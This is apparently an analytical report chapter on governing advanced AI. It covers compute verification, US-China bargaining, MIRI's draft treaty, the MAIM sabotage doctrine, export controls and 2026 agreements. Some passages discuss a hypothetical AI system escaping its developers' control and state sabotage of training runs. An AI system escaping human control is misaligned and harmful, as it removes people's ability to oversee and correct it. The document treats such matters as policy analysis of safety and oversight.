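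*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It lists common objections to the comparison, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the research. People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the technology changes quickly and unpredictably.

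Wide civilian use is a serious problem for inspection because a large data centre, unlike a nuclear plant, may hold the secrets of hundreds of companies. But an agreement covering only very large clusters would exempt most computers, and hashes or Confidential Computing could limit what inspectors see. Interest in such methods extends beyond the West. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, the Chinese researcher Dong Ting asks scientists in both countries to work out how independent checks could take place without exposing model weights or trade secrets.

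The objection that weights are easy to copy is harder to answer. A state that hides one copy of a model can make as many more as it likes, which it can't do with a warhead. Once someone has trained a forbidden model, inspectors could probably never prove that every copy was gone. They could restrict its large-scale use by limiting the chips available to run it. This would help less if a few copies could do serious harm, and Baker and colleagues accept that dangerous uses may not need many chips. Verification therefore has to work before or during training, or keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre.

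Small-scale research weakens the comparison further. The IAEA can keep using 8 kilograms of plutonium as its significant quantity because the physics of a bomb doesn't change. A similar threshold for chips would go out of date within months as research reduced the number needed, and that research may itself need few chips. Nuclear engineers also found easier routes to a bomb, such as the centrifuge, but they never cut the amount of plutonium needed by a factor of nine in two years.

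The comparison is stronger for physical monitoring of large sites. Under the INF Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet factory and monitored its gate (Uppsala University, 2026). Scher and Thiergart propose similar monitoring at data centre entrances to stop owners from secretly moving chips. A server full of chips is easier to hide than a missile, but inspectors could still watch a few exits instead of searching a whole country.

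Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show which nuclear methods would fail for AI. One study in her review, by Jeffrey Ding, found that countries needed more trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because sharing it could reveal sensitive information. Letting inspectors attach devices to a rival's most valuable chips would require more trust for the same reason. The United States and China have not reached that level of trust. In November 2026 they were still discussing how to share methods of testing advanced AI, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

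Baker's conclusion therefore seems reasonable for large training runs over the next few years, if governments do the preparation. It does not apply to small research projects or existing models. Governments that wanted an agreement before the verification technology was ready would have to give inspectors more access. As Scher and Thiergart suggest, inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras with existing equipment. But such visits would reveal more than a well-designed sensor would, so states would have to expose more under an early agreement than under a later one that relied on sensors.

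## Bargaining and enforcement over advanced AI

The United States and China lead the development of advanced AI, and an agreement to limit it would need both. China is closer to the United States in AI than the Soviet Union was in atomic weapons in 1946, because it already trains advanced models and makes some of its own chips. But China is still behind, and American negotiators would be asking a rival to stop before it caught up.

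### How far ahead the United States is

China appears to trail the United States only slightly in AI models but by a wide margin in chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compared models across many tests and estimated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States.

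*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a sample of large AI clusters, and China about 15%. These shares are rough because the sample covered only 10 to 20% of the world total in March 2025, and owners who want to hide their clusters are the least likely to appear in it.

American export controls are meant to keep China far behind the United States in AI chips. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the most advanced chip Chinese buyers could get with a licence was the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. He thought China was "probably many years behind" in building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Bessent was defending the controls, so he had a reason to describe the gap as large.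 According to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026), Alibaba is training its next flagship model on in-house chips and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's.

The two governments could therefore disagree about how much the American lead is worth. An American official who looks at chips may see a lead of many years, while a Chinese official who looks at models may expect to catch up soon.

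### What a state could give up

In 1946 the United States could have dismantled its bombs in front of witnesses and handed its plants to an international body. The assets behind an AI lead vary much more in how well inspectors could deal with them.

| Holding | Can inspectors count it? | Can a state hand it over? | Can a state prove it is gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories and their main machines | Yes, because they are few and large | Yes, in principle | Yes |
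| AI chips | Mostly, if sales records are good | Yes, or it can move them to monitored sites | Yes, for chips on a register |
| Trained models | No, because copies are easy to hide | It can hand over a copy and keep another | No |
| Know-how | No | It can share it but not take it back | No |

Chips are the most useful thing to bargain over. Inspectors could watch a state destroy 10,000 of them and check the serial numbers, but other chips might never have been registered. Anews reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told a congressional hearing on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. A register based on sales records would miss some of the smuggled chips.

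Trained models are much harder to trade. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Chinese companies have also published the weights of many of their strongest models, and nobody can recall the downloaded copies.

Countries cannot surrender know-how. An agreement could stop engineers from using what they know on large clusters, but they would still know it if the agreement collapsed. The country with the better engineers would then restart with an advantage, as the United States would have done with its experienced bomb-builders after 1946.

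### The price of a first stage

A register of chips is the obvious first stage, because inspectors need one before they can check much else. It would have drawbacks for both countries. American companies own most of the large American clusters and announce many of them, but a full register would show exactly how much capacity each site had and might expose military work. A rival could also use it to identify which buildings to attack.

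China would probably give up more. Its register would reveal any smuggled chips, which would help American officials find the smugglers. It would also show how many chips Chinese factories can make, and therefore how well the export controls are working. The survey of uranium in Baruch's plan had the same defect.

The United States can trade chips for this disclosure in small installments, which it could not do with atomic bombs in 1946. A tenth of the atomic stockpile was less than one bomb, but a government can license chip exports in lots of almost any size. Suppose the United States offered 100,000 chips in ten equal deliveries, each in return for access to another part of the Chinese register. If China stopped cooperating after the first delivery, the United States would have lost control of only 10,000 chips.

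The difficulty is finding a chip that China wants and the United States is willing to sell. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200. President Trump said after his November trip that he wanted to sell China only "older chips", and that he would accept selling none (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Better chips would appeal more to China, but they would also help it more if the agreement failed.

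A cap on training would be a more serious step. For the United States, the main cost would be commercial, because its companies have invested in the expectation of better models. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that Trump told a Fox News reporter in November that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". For China, a cap could mean accepting second place for as long as the agreement lasted. Stalin probably objected to international control partly for the same reason.

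The United States' lead gives it some protection if China cheats. Suppose both countries stop developing more advanced AI when China is seven months behind. If China secretly continues at a third of its normal speed, it needs 21 months to catch up, so the United States is still ahead if inspectors discover the violation after a year. If the United States cheats at the same speed, its lead grows from seven months to 11 over that year. Slow detection is therefore riskier for China, which would have good reason to demand strict inspection of American companies.

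This insurance works only if the danger is losing a race. If the danger is that developers lose control of a very capable system, a violator in second place could still cause the disaster.

### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), which MIRI published in November 2025, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. The halt would last until developers could proceed safely, but people could keep using existing models.

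The draft sets limits on the number of operations in a training run:

- a new model may use no more than 10²⁴ operations;
- further training of an existing model may use no more than 10²³;
- a developer must declare any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations and let the coalition's inspectors monitor it.

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is about three times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Scher and colleagues set it low to account for improvements in algorithms. If algorithms had kept improving at the central rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, training with 10²⁴ operations in 2026 would achieve about as much as training with 480 times as many in 2020.

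Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor their use. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 H100s, the largest group exempt from this rule, would need about five years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

Large declared sites would need constant monitoring because a data centre with 100,000 such chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours. That run would break the agreement but might not produce a dangerous model. However, the same chips could finish a run 100 times larger in 29 days.

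The draft also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify, such as work on training large models across scattered computers. The ban closes an important gap left by a limit on chips, but it would be the hardest part of the agreement to enforce, and governments would have to prohibit work that many scientists regard as ordinary computer science.

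Members would normally respond to a violation with diplomacy, trade restrictions or sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows "protective actions", including cyberattacks, chip seizures and military strikes on the hardware. Members could also take these actions against states outside the agreement. Members would promise not to treat a proportionate action against them as aggression.

Under the draft, owning a large undeclared cluster would itself be a violation, just as ownership alone would have been under the American consultants' plan of 1946. But the draft is less demanding than that plan because states and companies would keep their declared chips.

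Enforcement is the weaker part. Governments that promised not to treat an air strike as aggression might not keep that promise after an actual strike, particularly if the target had nuclear weapons. As with the penalties Baruch proposed, threats of sanctions or strikes would be more believable against a small state or a company than against China or the United States. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. They think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warn that further progress in AI could weaken it.

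### Sabotage without a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) proposes a form of enforcement that needs no agreement. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state close to overwhelming superiority in AI would be such a threat to its rivals that they would sabotage its project, and that no state would try to take a decisive lead because each could expect this response. It calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

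A rival would start with espionage. If it found a threatening project, it could secretly corrupt the training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on the chips or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought large AI projects were already vulnerable enough for this threat to exist. They wanted governments to make the threat more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation and building data centres away from cities. Inspections could also help by showing that a project was harmless.

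The proposal's main attraction is that it does not depend on trust or a Security Council vote. States already have spies and cyber weapons, and a government that expects sabotage might prefer a negotiated limit.

However, a threat deters only if the other side knows what will trigger it. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the proposal lacked clear red lines and that states would have to set them early, because nobody knows exactly when a project becomes dangerous. A state that waited for proof of superintelligence might act too late.

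Jason Ross Arnold raised a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can look for chips, data centres and electricity use, but an important advance may be an algorithm that a few researchers have tested on existing machines. A rival could therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one by mistake. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work even when red lines are somewhat ambiguous.

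An example with invented numbers shows how uncertainty affects the choice of weapon. Suppose a rival would lose 100 units if a project gave its owner a decisive lead. The rival loses 5 units by launching a secret cyberattack, which works half of the time, so the attack is worthwhile if the rival thinks the project has more than a 10% chance of succeeding. It loses 40 units by launching an air strike, because the strike may start a war. The strike works 80% of the time, so it is worthwhile only if the project's chance of succeeding is above 50%.

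If a government attacks when it sees a 10% chance that a rival's project will produce a decisive lead, nine out of ten attacks will hit projects that would never have produced one. If it waits until the chance is 50%, it might already be too late. Low-risk sabotage is therefore likely to happen too often, and the most forceful sabotage too late. Ambiguity about red lines may be tolerable when attacks are rare, but less so when a government has a reason to attack on weak suspicion.

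Past sabotage has also tended to delay programmes rather than end them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran went on to build many more. Iraq made its nuclear work secret after Israel bombed its reactor in 1981. An AI developer could respond similarly by spreading its chips across hidden sites and keeping several copies of its model's weights.

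Despite these problems, states may try to sabotage one another's AI projects even if no one recommends it. The criticisms are stronger arguments against relying on sabotage than against predicting it. The MIRI draft would at least define the violation in advance, but it has the same problem of escalation once a great power refuses to stop.

### Cutting off chips

Trade restrictions are a less dangerous way to apply pressure. The United States first limited exports of advanced chips to China in 2022 and has added to the rules several times. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again and restricted Chinese access to chips in foreign data centres, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power (The Straits Times). Anews reports that the new rules have slowed work on some Chinese models, but it does not name the models or say how long the delay was.

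These controls restrict China whatever it does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to accept inspection. To use them to enforce an agreement, the United States would have to offer to lift some of them if China complied and to restore them if it cheated. The trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol worked roughly this way, because a country could escape them by joining.

Cutting off chip imports also works slowly. If a state with a million advanced chips broke an agreement and lost all future imports, the chips it already had could still complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about three days. The sanction would hurt later, when the state needed to replace its chips or expand, so it could not stop a run that short, though it might deter a longer programme.

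The threat weakens as China makes more of its own chips. Trump has acknowledged this disadvantage of refusing to sell, saying "they'll make them themselves" (KJZZ). The threat also depends on other countries, above all the Netherlands, where ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. The Dutch foreign minister opposes an American bill that would tighten limits on exporting such equipment to China, and says his country makes its own export decisions, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

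Chinese leaders object to the controls as a whole. On 4 December a foreign ministry spokesman said that abusing export controls and creating a "technological iron curtain" were unpopular. But Beijing has proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking (Anews). Both governments therefore accept export controls in principle, at least for their own technology.

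### What companies promised in 2026

Calls for restraint became more prominent in the summer of 2026. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July, and in September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

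Placing evaluators inside a company is a real form of verification, because they could see much more than outsiders. But the arrangement is a promise by companies, and a company that disliked the evaluators' findings could end it. The Chinese government would also learn little from it unless Chinese officials trust the evaluators and can see their reports.

On 29 September President Trump signed a White House accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee the work, according to the Associated Press. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If an auditor found that a company had broken its promise, the government would need some other law to punish it.

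### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials were already discussing AI by then. AI and sales of the H200 were on the agenda when Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, The Next Web reported. In September the two governments held the first AI dialogue within their regular economic and trade consultations, during a round in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

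After a summit in Washington later that month, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced that the dialogue would continue and that they would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. Neither statement limits what a developer may build. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that the governments had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what they would have to tell each other.

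Such a channel could still be valuable. If an American data centre failed during a training run, officials might suspect Chinese sabotage, and a quick conversation could prevent retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. The hotline gave the two governments a way to talk in a crisis, though it did not verify compliance with any treaty.

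In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

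This would be the first restriction on the use of AI from the 2026 talks, but the evidence is weak. No written statement from the meeting includes it (VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's Xinhua news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's account is similar and mentions no limits on military systems (Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*).

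Even the American version leaves the main terms open. Human involvement could mean that one officer approves a whole operation or that a commander confirms every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Inspection would be difficult in any case, because a state could set the same system to run without a person's approval after the inspectors had left. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower version, that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

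Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details of their content, timing or application (KJZZ).

The next round of the formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether it took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result by early December. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

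| Proposal or arrangement | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Monitoring of chips, training and research | Sanctions, then sabotage or force |
| MAIM | Spying, with inspections as an option | Sabotage or force |
| American export controls | Licences and investigations of smuggling | Legal penalties and refusal to sell |
| Company evaluators | Outsiders working inside the company | No legal penalty |
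| White House accord | Outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | None announced | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | None announced | None announced |

No government has adopted the two proposals at the top of the table. The export controls are the only arrangement with legal force, and they do not require anyone to limit dangerous AI.

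### Whether to seek a binding agreement

Supporters of a binding agreement think governments have to act before they know exactly how dangerous the technology is, because a mistake with superintelligence may be impossible to correct. Scher and colleagues also argue that large-scale training still depends on chips that states can track, but that this could change as algorithms improve. Some politicians share their urgency, including Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, who called in November for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence (VOA).

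She was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, co-author of the sabotage proposal and now Meta's chief AI officer. Wang wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they were. He asked researchers to depart from the "default path", which is a much weaker request than asking governments for a treaty.

Trump's position has been less consistent. During the November trip he said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd), but he has also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA). He told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argues that American labs must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese ones. If Trump and Bessent both believe this, they would see an agreement that slowed American companies as a loss of security.

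Other critics doubt the danger itself. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because people and organisations take time to adopt it. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. They think strict limits on who may develop AI would be hard to enforce and would concentrate the technology in a few hands, which could make society more fragile.

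Much of the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose a government would gain 50 units by building superintelligence first and lose 1,000 if the system escaped control. Building it is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below about 5%. An official who puts the risk at 1% and a researcher who puts it at 20% will therefore give opposite advice, even if they agree about everything else. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this probability.

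The calculation also assumes that a government can avoid the catastrophe by holding back. If its rival would build the same system anyway, holding back alone gives up the 50 units and leaves most of the danger. A government that fears superintelligence therefore has good reason to want an agreement, but only one that would stop the other side. Weak verification is thus a more serious objection for people who take the risk seriously than for those who do not.

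Some proposals ask for less at first. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the Chinese and US governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Each government could impose these duties on its own companies without giving up chips or accepting foreign inspectors. Common tests would not stop a secret project or settle which country leads, but they would give officials from both countries some practice in judging the same evidence. Either side could also withdraw without having given up much.
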